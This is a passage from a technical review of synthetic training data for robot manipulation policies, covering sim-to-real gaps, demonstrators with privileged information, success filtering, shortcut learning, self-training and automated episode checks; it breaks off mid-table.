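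There is no agreed ratio for mixing synthetic and real data. *InternVLA-A1* (2026), from the group behind InternData-A1, gives that dataset a sampling weight of 0.64 and combines it with real-robot data and human video, even though the group had already shown that synthetic pre-training could match a large real dataset. Qwen-VLA's own synthetic data made up only 3.7% of its mixture, DreamGen used equal parts synthetic and real data, and the best ratio for Ego2Robot's converted video depended on the benchmark. The ratios in published models partly reflect which data their developers had, and a developer probably has to try several on their own robot.

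GraspVLA uses another form of joint training, in which the two sources supply different labels. Writing $s=1$ for a synthetic example and $s=0$ for an internet picture, its loss is in essence

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}+s\,\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{\text{grasp}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}\bigr)$$

The network learns to find the object from both synthetic examples and internet pictures, but it learns to move only from the synthetic examples. Internet pictures contain no robot actions, and training this way avoids having to invent actions for them.

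### Whether anything can replace real data

In a 2025 essay called *Sporks of AGI*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argued against relying on simulation, human video and hand-held grippers as substitutes for real robot data. He compared them to a spork, which does the work of a spoon and a fork but does neither job well.

Levine points out that a person has to decide how each substitute corresponds to the robot, for example by writing the simulator's friction model or choosing which two fingertips become a gripper. The robot can then learn only behaviour that the substitute can show, that also works in reality, and that the model treats as the same in both. More capable models are better able to distinguish the substitute from reality, so this overlap shrinks as models improve. A developer could hide the differences, for instance by removing detail from the images, but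 the model would then lose the ability to pick up detail that makes a large model useful. Levine concludes that substitutes can supplement real data but shouldn't replace it.

Readers raised some good objections to the essay. One pointed out that tennis players build much of their skill through drills before facing strong opponents, so the useful question is how much real data a robot needs. Another suggested that robotics is short of diverse data more than real data. A typical dataset covers a handful of set-ups, whereas language models learn from many languages and subjects. A third hoped that image generators would improve quickly enough to keep simulated scenes indistinguishable from real ones.

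*MolmoB0T* makes the most direct case for scale and diversity, arguing that the main obstacle has been access to large, varied and open simulation pipelines rather than an unclosable gap between simulation and reality. MolmoBot-Pi0's lead over π0 supports this, as do the simulated tasks that matched real ones at a 1-to-1 ratio. InternData-A1 matched π0 on nine real tasks, which is good evidence that pre-training doesn't require real data.

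Other results fit Levine's view better. The exchange rate rose to 8 when the object was moving or the instruction had to be understood, and Wei and colleagues found a ceiling that only real data raised. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that simulators cannot easily show tasks such as tying shoelaces and threading a needle, and MolmoBot's tests likewise covered only what its simulator handles. The two sides are closer on the need for data from the robot's workplace than their headlines suggest, since *MolmoB0T* itself says that reliable use may require such data, including the policy's own failures.

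They also have different goals. Levine told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that Physical Intelligence wants general-purpose models that could in principle control any robot to perform any task. A policy's success at putting mugs in bowls in four rooms doesn't refute a claim about that goal. Neither side is neutral, since Levine's company trains on real data and the teams reporting the best results for simulation built the datasets and ran the trials.

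Levine's claim about larger models remains largely untested. MolmoBot and GraspVLA both freeze the network that processes images, which Ai2 did partly to keep MolmoBot from overfitting to the simulator's appearance. This is a mild form of the hiding that Levine warns about, and it may hurt performance more as tasks depend on finer visual detail. In the kitchen, a small Ai2 policy with 108 million trainable parameters succeeded in 37% of trials, compared with 70% for MolmoBot. The larger model made better use of the same simulated data, but the two also have different architectures. Testing the claim properly would require training several sizes of one architecture on the same mixture and measuring, on a real robot, whether the benefit of the synthetic episodes shrinks as the model grows.

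## How synthetic data misleads a policy

A policy can reproduce its training episodes almost perfectly and still fail on a real robot, because it learned something from them that isn't true of the real task. One cause is the sim-to-real gap in appearance and physics. Another is that a scripted demonstrator may act on information that the cameras don't show. Most pipelines also throw away failed attempts, which changes the distribution of the remaining episodes. And if every scene comes with only one task, the policy can learn to ignore its instruction. The imitation loss can stay low in all of these cases, so developers can't rely on it to detect them.

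### Images that look rendered

A neural network relies on whatever in an image predicts the recorded action. In a rendered kitchen, the way the renderer draws edges might leave a thin bright line along the rim of every mug. If that line is the easiest way to find the mug, the policy learns to look for it. Real camera images don't contain the line, so the policy must rely on features it barely learned to use.

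*FetchMan* (2026) trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to walk to an object and pick it up, using cameras on its head and wrist. The paper compared two vision encoders, the part of the network that turns an image into features, and kept everything else the same. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 67% of trials with DINOv3, whose weights stayed fixed during training, and 42% with SigLIP. On the real robot, the SigLIP version succeeded in 8.3% of trials that involved only handling the object, and in none that also required walking. The final policy, which also had reinforcement learning, reached 73.3% on the real walking task. The paper attributes DINOv3's advantage to how well it captures geometry, which differs less between rendered and real images than colour and texture do.

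SigLIP can still work, however. MolmoBot also uses a SigLIP encoder, inside a vision-language model, and it did well on a real arm.

Freezing the encoder, which has already been trained on ordinary photographs, is a common way to keep it from adapting to the quirks of a renderer. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) gives this as one reason for freezing, along with faster training. Its policies learned from plain, quickly rendered images, without real training data, and still transferred to a real arm on tasks that included picking up a cube and inserting a peg.

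Image augmentation changes the training pictures at random. According to *MolmoB0T*, Ai2 altered the colours and sharpness, blurred some images, reduced the number of colour levels and turned some images grey. If a mug's shade changes every time the policy sees it, the shade stops being a useful cue. But some tasks depend on colour. MolmoBot-Data has about 28,600 episodes in which two containers differ only in colour and the instruction names one of them. Turning one of those images grey removes the only clue to the right container, so a developer has to do so sparingly.

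Freezing the encoder also has a drawback, because features that describe photographs well may leave out details needed to control a gripper. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compared two otherwise identical policies in LIBERO. The policy with a trained encoder succeeded 97.0% of the time and the one with a frozen encoder 77.2%, slightly below the 78.1% for an encoder trained from random weights. A probe also recovered much less action-related information from the frozen encoder's features, with an $R^2$ of 0.24 rather than 0.81.

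LIBERO's training and test images come from the same simulator, so that comparison measures the harm from freezing the vision encoder but not the intended benefit. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (2026) did test across a visual gap, but in the opposite direction, with VLAs trained on real recordings and run in a simulator. Freezing the encoder still cut success by 40%. *MAPS* (2025), however, found that freezing the vision encoder generally helped, although some choices of what to freeze improved results on one benchmark and worsened them on another.

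A compromise is to use two encoders, one frozen and one trained. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports that this raised OpenVLA's average success from 35.0% to 55.6% on four simulated tasks. The test images closely resembled the training images, so the result is better evidence on keeping fine detail than on transfer from rendered to real images. None of these results settles whether to freeze the encoder for a particular robot, so the developer has to compare the options on the real arm.

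### Physics that doesn't hold

Even with perfect images, a movement learned in simulation can fail if real objects respond differently. Suppose the mug weighs 3 newtons (about 300 grams) and each of the two fingers presses on its handle with force $N$. Friction holds the mug's weight $W$ if

$$2\mu N \ge W$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. In the simulator $\mu$ is 0.6 and the script presses with 3 newtons, so friction can carry 3.6 newtons and the mug stays in the grip. The episode passes the success check and goes into the dataset. The real mug is wet and its $\mu$ is 0.4. The same grip carries only 2.4 newtons, and the mug starts to slide with an acceleration of about 2 metres per second squared. It drops 5 cm in less than a quarter of a second, before a policy that commits to one-second chunks can react.

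Delay causes similar problems. If the real arm follows its commands a tenth of a second later than the simulated one and moves at 20 cm per second, the gripper is still 2 cm short of the handle when the fingers begin to close. MolmoBot-Engine allows for one kind of delay by giving its simulated Franka gripper half a second to close, then holding the arm still for another tenth of a second so that the grasp can settle.

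The broadest evidence on physics comes from *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei et al., 2025), which tested more than 40 policies in over 800 real trials and another 200 in over 40,000 simulated trials. It suggests that accurate physics may matter more than realistic images. This makes sense for pushing, because friction constantly affects how the object slides and turns, whereas a firmly grasped object moves with the hand.

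Simulators also have to model the robot's own motors. *FetchMan* compared policies that output changes in position with ones that output absolute targets. On the real humanoid, the version with absolute targets succeeded in 16.7% of the handling trials and none of the walking ones. Ai2 found the opposite on the Franka arm. This is likely because real motors don't follow commands exactly as simulated ones do, and the better format depends on the robot.

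The direct remedy is to measure the real friction, damping and delay and put them into the simulator. As the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out, this calibration needs real data, so an entirely synthetic dataset may still depend on real measurements. The usual alternative is domain randomization.

Randomization only partly solves the mug problem, because the cameras don't show friction. Suppose the script grips with a random force between 2 and 6 newtons, the simulator draws $\mu$ between 0.3 and 0.9, and the pipeline drops every episode in which the mug slips. At the real mug's $\mu$ of 0.4, any grip below 3.75 newtons fails. About 44% of the attempted episodes use such a weak grip. The filter removes many of them, but weak grips still make up 33% of the remaining episodes, because some simulated mugs were less slippery than the real one. A policy that copied this mixture would drop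 the wet mug about one time in three. A grip of at least 5 newtons would hold the mug at every $\mu$ in the range, but might crush a paper cup.

Tian and colleagues argue that robot hardware tolerates small control errors and that many tasks need only roughly correct contact. For example, putting a mug in the sink still succeeds if the mug lands 1 cm to the left. With the wet mug, however, a moderate error in one number is enough to make an otherwise reliable grasp fail every time.

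### Demonstrators that know too much

A script reads exact positions from the simulator, while the policy that imitates it has only images. When the images don't settle what the script will do, the policy has to guess. Let $s$ be the full state that the demonstrator $\pi^*$ knows and $o$ what the policy observes. A policy that imitates perfectly learns

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\sum_s p(s\mid o)\,\pi^*(a\mid s)$$

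This is the demonstrator's choice of action $a$, averaged over every state that looks the same to the policy.

Suppose a mug is in one of two closed cupboards, and the script that generates the episodes uses the mug's location to open the correct one every time. The policy can't observe the location. Half of its training episodes open the left cupboard and half the right, so it learns to choose at random. Half of the time it finds an empty cupboard, and no episode shows what to do next, because the script never opened an empty one. A script that didn't use the mug's location, and instead opened the left cupboard first and then the right if the left was empty, would take longer but would teach the policy to search.

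DAgger doesn't help here if the same script supplies the new labels. At the empty cupboard, the script's labels would show the policy where to go next, but when both cupboards are closed, they would still depend on information the policy doesn't have.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of training a student on a demonstrator that has information the student lacks, using the driving simulator CARLA. The usual demonstrator in CARLA is PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that knows the exact position and speed of every road user. It brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, whom the student's cameras can't see, and it drives through gaps that are safe only for a driver that knows the exact speeds of other cars. Suppose an oncoming car is 40 metres away at 10 metres per second and a turn takes 3.5 seconds. The car arrives after 4 seconds, so the turn is safe. If the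 car were approaching at 12 metres per second and the student misjudged its speed as 10, the student would make the same turn, but the car would arrive after 3.3 seconds, before the turn was complete.

The researchers rewrote the demonstrator so that it reacts only to road users and traffic lights within the student's camera view. It also slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes near visible hazards without waiting for a predicted collision, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across traffic. They then trained the same student network on the same amount of driving from each demonstrator. The score multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty for each infraction, with 100 as the maximum:

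| Student | Longest6 v2 (routes of about 2 km) | Bench2Drive (about 150 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Trained on the rewritten demonstrator | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Also redesigned to handle the route better | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Also given three route points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The demonstrator's score hardly changed, at 73 for both versions on the long routes, so the student improved because the driving was easier to learn from. The student's gain of 11.5 points is well beyond the variation between the three training runs for each result. The gain on short routes may be much smaller partly because of how the score is calculated, since a long route gives the car more chances to collect penalties.

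The last two rows concern another difference between the information given to the demonstrator and the student. The demonstrator follows a detailed route, while the student originally received only one upcoming point on it. When that point was in the next lane, the student steered straight for it regardless of traffic. The redesign made this less common, but the car also left its route more often, because steering for the point had been how it returned to the route after a mistake.

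Even the best student, with more data, more sensors and a larger network, scored 62 on the long routes, compared with the demonstrator's 73. In a town absent from its training data, the best student scored 4.0 on a distance-adjusted version of the measure, compared with 58.5 for PDM-Lite. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between student and demonstrator largely to compounding errors. They also had to tune the rewritten demonstrator specifically for driving, and they leave open whether the method would help with learned or human demonstrators.

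Robot-arm researchers can restrict a script in a similar way, for example by hiding any object that hasn't yet appeared in the camera images. They can also withhold the exact state from the policy. In *One Phase Is Enough*, the policy acts on images from the start, while a separate network called the critic receives the simulator's state and estimates how well an attempt is going. These estimates guide the policy's training without making it copy actions it couldn't have chosen from images. The drawback is that the simulator has to render images for every attempt.

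### What remains when only successes count

Dropping failed attempts keeps bad actions out of the dataset, but it also makes difficult scenes rarer. Suppose 20% of attempts are hard, perhaps because the mug's handle faces the wall. Hard attempts succeed 40% of the time and easy ones 90%. The share of hard scenes among the successes is

$$\frac{0.2\times 0.4}{0.2\times 0.4+0.8\times 0.9}=\frac{0.08}{0.80}=10\%$$

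Hard scenes made up a fifth of the attempts but make up only a tenth of the dataset. A developer could restore the balance by sampling each remaining hard episode 2.25 times as often, but those episodes probably come from the easiest of the hard scenes. If the arm can never reach a handle less than 3 cm from the wall, the dataset will have no episodes with such a handle to sample.

Keeping only successful episodes can bias where objects start, and the size of this bias differs between datasets. *MesA* (2026) compared objects' starting positions before MimicGen ran with those in the successful episodes, and found parts of the workspace over- or under-represented by no more than about 15%. Mandlekar and colleagues divided the possible starting layouts into coarse bins and counted how many contained at least one episode. They confirmed a bias in some of their datasets and warned that this method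 can miss other biases, since one episode is enough to mark a bin as covered. *DemoHLM* (2025), which generates humanoid episodes from one demonstration, shows why the bias is hard to avoid. Widening the range of starting positions made the trained policies more robust but reduced the share of attempts that succeeded.

Sparse coverage in synthetic data can lower a policy's success rate. In *One-Shot Real-World Demonstration Synthesis for Scalable Bimanual Manipulation* (2025), researchers generated episodes of unscrewing a cap at positions on a grid. The policy succeeded 76.7% of the time at new positions when trained with a 10-by-10 grid, compared with 53.3% for a 6-by-6 grid. The denser grid has almost three times as many positions, so that policy may also have trained on more episodes.

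Filtering by success also removes recoveries. When the gripper misses the handle, the attempt usually fails and the pipeline drops it, so the policy sees few examples of misses or how to correct them. Its own errors then compound because it hasn't learned to recover from them.

A successful episode can also be a poor training example. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) trained π0.5, a VLA, on either human demonstrations or successful synthetic ones, with the same number of episodes, source of starting positions and training budget. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the policy succeeded 97.8% of the time when trained on the human data and 55.3% when trained on the synthetic data. The synthetic paths were about as varied as the human ones, but almost every synthetic episode differed from the human ones in how jerky its motion was and how often its commands hit their limits. Regenerating the data raised success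 to only 60.2%, and a success check couldn't detect whatever caused the gap.

Added noise and scripted retries, as in MolmoBot-Engine, are the usual remedies. Retries also keep more hard scenes in the dataset. MolmoBot-Engine allows up to three retries, or four tries per attempt. If each try at a hard scene succeeds 40% of the time independently, 87% of attempts at hard scenes eventually succeed, and these scenes make up about 18% of the dataset instead of 10%. The improvement disappears if the layout itself causes the failure, because the script fails the same way each time.

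WANDA's Corrective State Expansion has the clearest measured benefit, more than tripling the average score on a real robot. Plots by Guo and colleagues show denser and more varied robot poses around each target, where small errors in driving and reaching leave the robot.

These methods can miss mistakes that only the trained policy makes, such as grasping the mug by its rim and tilting it. *IntervenGen* (2024) therefore starts with a person correcting a few of the policy's own mistakes. The software then runs the policy until it makes another mistake, and adapts a recorded correction to the new position. The training data includes the correction but not the mistake. Like the other methods, however, IntervenGen drops any episode in which the correction fails, so corrections for the mistakes that are hardest to undo remain the rarest in the data.

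### Scenes that give away the instruction

Suppose every episode in a white kitchen has the instruction "put the mug in the sink" and every episode in a blue kitchen has "put the mug in the cupboard". A policy can fit this data perfectly either by following the instruction or by going by the colour of the kitchen. If colour is easier to learn, the policy learns to go by colour, and it puts the mug in the sink even when told to use the cupboard in the white kitchen. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

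Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, demonstrated it with real episodes. They fine-tuned π0 on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the cameras. The policy succeeded in only 20% of the swapped trials and often did the task that belonged to the camera. They then tried two remedies:

| Training data | Success after the swap | Shortcut score (0 is best) |
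|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera position each | 20% | 0.6 |
| Plus a third task filmed from both positions | 75% | 0 |
| Plus generated images from the other position | 55% | 0.15 |

People assigned the shortcut score by judging how far the robot went towards the wrong task. The third task didn't add the missing combinations of camera and instruction, but showing one task from both camera positions was enough, because the position then no longer determined what the robot should do.

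The same thing happens in much larger datasets. When three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment were told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, they went to pick up a cola can instead. The cola can task appears only in another part of the dataset, which a different laboratory recorded.

Xing and colleagues also derived how strongly scenes and tasks are linked when a dataset consists of two equal parts with nothing in common:

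$$\bar{I}=\frac{4}{C+4}$$

Here $C$ measures the variety within the two parts by adding up the entropies, in bits, of each part's tasks and scenes. $\bar I$ is 1 when the scene determines the task and 0 when the two are independent. With one kitchen and one task in each part, $C$ is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1. With four equally common kitchens and four equally common tasks in each part, freely combined, each entropy is 2 bits, so $C$ is 8 and $\bar I$ is 0.33. It doesn't reach 0 because the kitchen still identifies which part an episode comes from. Kitchens or tasks that appear in both parts weaken the link between scene and task further.

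More variety in the training data doesn't help if the varied factors always appear in the same pairs. In one simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave every task its own position. The policy's success rate on new combinations of task and camera position fell to zero.

If each scene in the training data has only one instruction, a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene and ignore the instruction. Synthetic data can avoid this problem more easily than real data, because a simulator can run every task in every kitchen with almost no extra effort. But a pipeline such as RoboInF, which writes instructions to suit each scene, could create the problem if it wrote only one per scene. The remedy is to give each scene several instructions that require different movements, as SimLingo does for driving.

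Covering every combination of factors has practical limits. Twenty kitchens, twenty tasks and ten camera positions make 4,000 combinations, and some tasks can't be done in some of the kitchens. Xing and colleagues recommend holding less important factors fixed and systematically varying the important ones. That requires knowing which factors a policy might exploit, but they haven't identified the specific shortcuts policies learn from a dataset as large as Open X-Embodiment.

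Benchmarks can hide shortcuts when the test scenes match the training scenes. LIBERO's demonstrations come from people steering a simulated arm, and many VLAs score above 90% on its tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that these scores mostly reflect memorised links between scenes and actions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes one aspect of the scene at a time. These are average success rates for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version:

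| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All seven kinds of change | 15.6% | 69.6% |

The seventh kind is image noise. OpenVLA-OFT performs well under new lighting and backgrounds but fails in most trials when the arm starts in a different position. Its 79.5% success rate with changed instructions is harder to interpret, because a policy that ignored the words and recognised the scene would also be unaffected by new wording.

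Newer models do much better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 points higher than π0.5, and 96.2% when the robot starts in a different position. According to the same paper, changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain unsolved. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) measures how far each policy's score falls from its score in unchanged scenes, so that a policy doesn't look robust just because it scored higher in the unchanged scenes.

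### Policies trained on their predecessors' episodes

Some developers use a trained policy to generate training episodes for its successor. The policy attempts tasks, a check keeps the successful attempts, and the next version trains on them. The policy uses no information that its successor will lack, but the data is now selected for success in every round.

The effect depends on where each round's scenes come from. Suppose each round starts from the scenes in the previous round's successful episodes, and the policy still succeeds on 40% of hard scenes and 90% of easy ones. The share of hard scenes falls from 20% to 10%, then to 4.7% and 2.1%. If the simulator draws fresh scenes each round, the share stays at 10% unless the policy gets better or worse at the hard ones.

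The actions in the data can also become less varied. If a policy passes the glass on the left 70% of the time and succeeds slightly more often on that side, each round adds more examples of passing on the left. *SIME* (2025) warns that a policy trained on its own episodes can settle on a single way of doing a task, and that such data mainly reinforces what the policy already does. SIME therefore makes the policy explore different ways of handling an object before selecting training data.

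The best-known evidence of harm comes from language models. *DIVE* (2025) summarises research showing that models trained on their own output can gradually lose information about the original data, an effect called model collapse. It also notes the common advice to keep a balanced share of human-written data in the training data. The robotics equivalent would be to keep the original demonstrations in every round of training.

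The few measurements from robotics are more encouraging. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) tested a method called ORCHID for three rounds. The researchers plotted the starting states from which the policy succeeded and measured the area inside the outermost points. The area grew from 79.7 to 85.6, 90.7 and then 94.5, so the policy succeeded from a wider range of starting states. But the area depends only on the outermost points, so it would not shrink if successes became rare in the middle.

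*Learning from Failure* (2026) corrects the actions in failed episodes instead of dropping those episodes. In each round, the robot acts in the real world, and the next policy trains on both the successes and the repaired failures, so difficult situations stay in the data. Each round's real attempts also help correct the learned model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions. The repairs depend on that model, though, so a wrong prediction can introduce a new mistake.

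Three rounds of improvement don't rule out a later decline. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a language model trained by simple reinforcement learning on programming tasks improved and then collapsed on the same tasks. The researchers think that training strengthened useful habits the model already had, then narrowed the model to brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards.

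## Checking each episode

Imitation loss can be low despite these problems, so developers also have to check the episodes themselves. Running the fastest checks first leaves fewer episodes for the slow ones. The table lists seven checks, roughly from fastest to slowest, with the mug episode as the example.

| Check | Input | Test | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| File structure and timing | the stored file | 600 frames, 300 sets of actions, evenly spaced timestamps | every image lags its action by a fifth of a second |
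| Joint, speed and collision limits | joint angles and a model of the arm | every angle, speed and clearance is within its limit | the gripper closes smoothly 2 cm beside the handle |
| Replay of the stored actions | the actions and the starting scene | the mug moves as it did in the record | the simulated mug is less slippery than a real one |
| Programmed test of success | object positions in the simulator | the mug rests in the sink and the gripper has let go | the arm knocked over the glass on the way |
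| Agreement of instruction and outcome | the instruction and some frames | the robot did what the instruction asks | the mug slipped briefly between two of the frames |
| Plausibility of generated video | some frames | objects keep their shape and move only when something moves them | the video is right but the actions are wrong |
| Agreement of video and actions | the video and the actions | the arm makes the same movement in both | the grip is too loose to hold the mug |

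Which checks are useful depends on how the episode was made. A simulator renders its images from the motion it computed, so the video and the actions match unless a storage error occurs. A generated video comes without object positions, so a program can't test whether the mug reached the sink. Developers who use generated video therefore depend mostly on the last three checks, which use neural networks and are wrong much more often.

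### Files, limits and replays

Counting is enough to find many storage faults. Suppose the wrist camera drops three frames early in the mug episode. Software that pairs images and actions by their order in the file would then match each later action with an image taken a fifth of a second too late. The count of 297 frames instead of 300 reveals the fault. The correct count depends on the format, though. *Echo Foundry*, the commercial dataset of simulated robot-arm episodes, stores one more depth image than there are steps in each episode, because it includes the view after the last action. A check that required equal counts would reject every episode.

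A speed check needs one subtraction per joint and step:

$$v_t = f\,\lvert q_{t+1}-q_t\rvert$$

Here $q_t$ is the joint's angle at step $t$ and $f$ is the number of steps per second. At 15 steps per second, a jump of 0.2 radians means 3 radians per second, which is too fast for a joint limited to 2 radians per second. In *Ego2Robot*, Wang, Lin and colleagues first mark single frames with faults such as self-collisions, and later drop a trajectory if too many of its frames are invalid, so one bad frame doesn't rule out a whole episode.

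A replay feeds the stored actions back into a simulator from the same starting scene. If the episode came from a simulator, the outcome should be the same, so a different outcome points to a fault such as two swapped joints. Recordings from real robots are harder to replay. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating robots in simulated copies of real scenes, explains that a slight error in an object's position changes the moment of contact, so actions that succeeded in reality can fail in the simulator. Its software therefore makes up to eight attempts, shifting the object by up to 1 cm along each axis and turning it by any angle, and stops at the first success.

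Retries save good episodes but also let more bad ones through. A faulty sequence with an independent 10% chance of succeeding by luck on each try would pass within eight tries 57% of the time. Rotating the object randomly also works better for a bowl than for a mug, whose handle has to face the gripper.

A real robot can also replay actions. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used this in *VeriTouch* to compare inverse dynamics models (IDMs). They took ten real test recordings for each of five tasks, inferred the actions from the video alone, and ran them from matching starting scenes. The actions from their own IDM succeeded in 94% of replays, compared with 74% for DreamGen's. Because the videos were real, none of the failures came from errors that a video model would add. Replaying every episode this way would take nearly as much robot time as recording new ones, but a small sample is enough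 to choose an IDM.

### Success tests and their evidence

A programmed success test applies the same rule to every episode of a task, so a mistake in it affects them all. In the simulation system RoboGen, for example, language models write the tasks and their rewards. According to *Physical AI*, 6 of its 155 generated tasks (4%) had a faulty reward or a faulty division into subtasks. At 300 episodes per task, these faults could affect 1,800 episodes.

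A yes-or-no result also hides how an episode succeeded or failed. *Echo Foundry* stores the evidence with each result and keeps the failures:

| Outcome | Episodes | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 8,241 (81.3%) | every object in place and no problems flagged |
| Flagged success | 1,057 (10.4%) | the goal reached, with details of each problem |
| Failure | 835 (8.2%) | the physical reason and the distance in millimetres |

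One example in its documentation records that the robot touched the table at frame 142, to a depth of 0.4 mm, and that a neighbouring cube moved 29.8 mm. Without rerunning the simulation, a developer could accept the light contact but reject any episode that moves another object by more than 1 cm. A similar record of the mug episode would show that the arm had pushed the glass 3 cm, even though the mug ended up in the sink.

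The dataset also lists an average of 4.4 rejected grasps per episode, with the reason for each rejection. All of these claims come from the maker, Echo Labs, which had not yet published results from a real robot. Any errors in the simulator's physics would affect the measurements.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can check whether a video matches its instruction. RoboCurate (Kim et al.) shows Gemini 3 Pro eight frames of each generated video, and the model relabels any video that doesn't follow its instruction. In a 20-second episode, however, eight frames are nearly three seconds apart, so the robot could drop a mug and pick it up again between two of them.

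In *EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model describes the images before it judges them. Each stage of the task passes only if the model accepts it in at least two out of three checks. Repeating the check with the same model corrects occasional mistakes, but not faults that the model consistently misses.

Automatic judges can differ widely from people. Jang and colleagues had both people and models judge whether generated videos followed their instructions. For Hunyuan's videos of new behaviours, people accepted 14.9% and GPT-4o accepted 38.3%. For WAN2.1's videos of a simulated kitchen, people accepted 91.7% and Qwen2.5-VL only 18.8%. Jang and colleagues report an average correlation above 0.9 between the automatic and human ratings. But a judge can be consistently too strict or too generous without lowering the correlation, so it can rank video models correctly and still be a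 poor filter for individual episodes.

Newer judges also disagree. Wang, Jiang and colleagues had two models judge the same videos from Cosmos-Super, a video generator. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted 69.3% and GPT-6.1 Terra accepted 36.0%. For videos from their own generator, Qwen3-VL-8B again accepted 69.3%, while GPT-6.1 Terra accepted all of them. Qwen3-VL-8B received 49 frames and GPT-6.1 Terra received eight.

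Physical plausibility is even harder to judge. Jang and colleagues warn that their automatic judges sometimes hallucinate, especially about physics. To measure such errors, Wang, Jiang and colleagues had people label 100 generated videos on seven criteria, such as whether solid objects pass through each other and whether an object's movement fits what the robot did to it. GPT-6 Astra agreed with people on 65.7% of the 700 judgments and GPT-5.6 Sol on 57.0%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

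A 9-billion-parameter model reached 74.9% after fine-tuning on 951 labelled examples. Before fine-tuning, it gave a usable answer for only 2 of the 100 videos. A few days of labelling may therefore help more than using a stronger general model, although the same team built both the judge and its test.

### How RoboCurate compares video and actions

A judge that sees only the video can't tell whether the stored actions match it. Suppose a generated video shows the gripper moving straight to the mug, but the IDM infers a path that swings 10 cm to the left. The video is plausible and follows the instruction, yet the policy would learn the wrong movement. RoboCurate turns the actions into a second video so that a classifier can compare like with like:

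1. A vision-language model scores the generated video from 1 to 5 for the plausibility of the arm's movement. RoboCurate normally drops videos that score below 3.
2. A simulator replays the inferred actions with a virtual copy of the robot and records a video. The scene contains no objects to handle, because only the robot's movement matters.
3. A frozen video encoder, V-JEPA 2, converts 16 frames from each video into numerical features.
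4. A small classifier reads both sets of features and returns the probability that the movements match. RoboCurate keeps the episode if this probability is above 0.5.

The classifier has to learn to recognize when the two videos match despite differences in background and lighting. Kim and colleagues teach it with real episodes, whose recorded actions are known to be right. They replay those actions in the simulator and pair the resulting video with the real one as an example of a match.

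Mismatched pairs come from the same recordings, and nobody has to label any pairs by hand. The researchers pair a real video with a replay that starts at least five frames earlier or later, or with a replay of another episode that uses the same kind of skill. Some pairs combine both changes. For example, the mug video might be paired with the replay of someone putting a plate in the sink. Both show picking and placing, so the classifier has to compare the movements instead of recognising the type of task.

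For a pair with features $z_{\text{video}}$ and $z_{\text{replay}}$, the classifier $g$ computes a probability $p$, and training minimises the usual loss for a yes-or-no question:

$$p=\sigma\bigl(g(z_{\text{video}},z_{\text{replay}})\bigr),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $y$ is 1 for a matching pair and 0 for a mismatched one. For a mismatched pair, the loss is 2.3 if the classifier gives a match a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if it gives a match a probability of 0.1.

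Four out of five training pairs match, so a well-calibrated classifier would return 0.8 for a pair that offers no clue either way. RoboCurate would keep that episode because its cut-off is 0.5. It therefore rejects only pairs with fairly strong signs of a mismatch.

The method also can't detect small errors that matter for a grasp. The encoder receives images of 256 by 256 pixels, so if the view is one metre wide, a gripper that is 1 cm off appears less than three pixels from where it should be. Because the replay has no mug, the comparison also can't show whether the fingers would hold one.

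### What the filter adds

Kim and colleagues tested RoboCurate on GR-1 Tabletop, a simulated benchmark with 24 tasks for a humanoid robot. They pre-trained GR00T N1.5, a VLA from NVIDIA, on 3,000 real episodes, with or without 10,000 synthetic ones. They then fine-tuned each version on either 300 or 1,000 of the benchmark's own demonstrations per task:

| Pre-training data | 300 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
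|---|---|---|
| Real only | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Real and DreamGen-style synthetic | 19.5% | 32.1% |
| Real and more varied synthetic, unfiltered | 22.7% | 34.0% |
| Real and more varied synthetic, filtered | 29.3% | 34.6% |

Filtering added 6.6 points with 300 demonstrations but only 0.6 with 1,000, and that second gain is well within chance for 1,200 trials per figure. This suggests that enough correct demonstrations can undo most of the harm from faulty pre-training data. If so, filtering matters most to developers with few demonstrations, who also have the most reason to use synthetic data. The synthetic episodes were still useful with 1,000 demonstrations, adding 6.1 points even without filtering.

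The filtered version trained on all the synthetic data, including the faulty episodes, for 50,000 steps, then on only the filtered data for the last 10,000. The gain therefore comes from filtering the data for only the last sixth of pre-training, and the results don't show whether filtering from the start would do better.

To find out whether a video judge would have been enough, the researchers repeated the test with other filters, using 300 demonstrations per task:

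| Filter | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked whether the video breaks the laws of physics | 22.8% |
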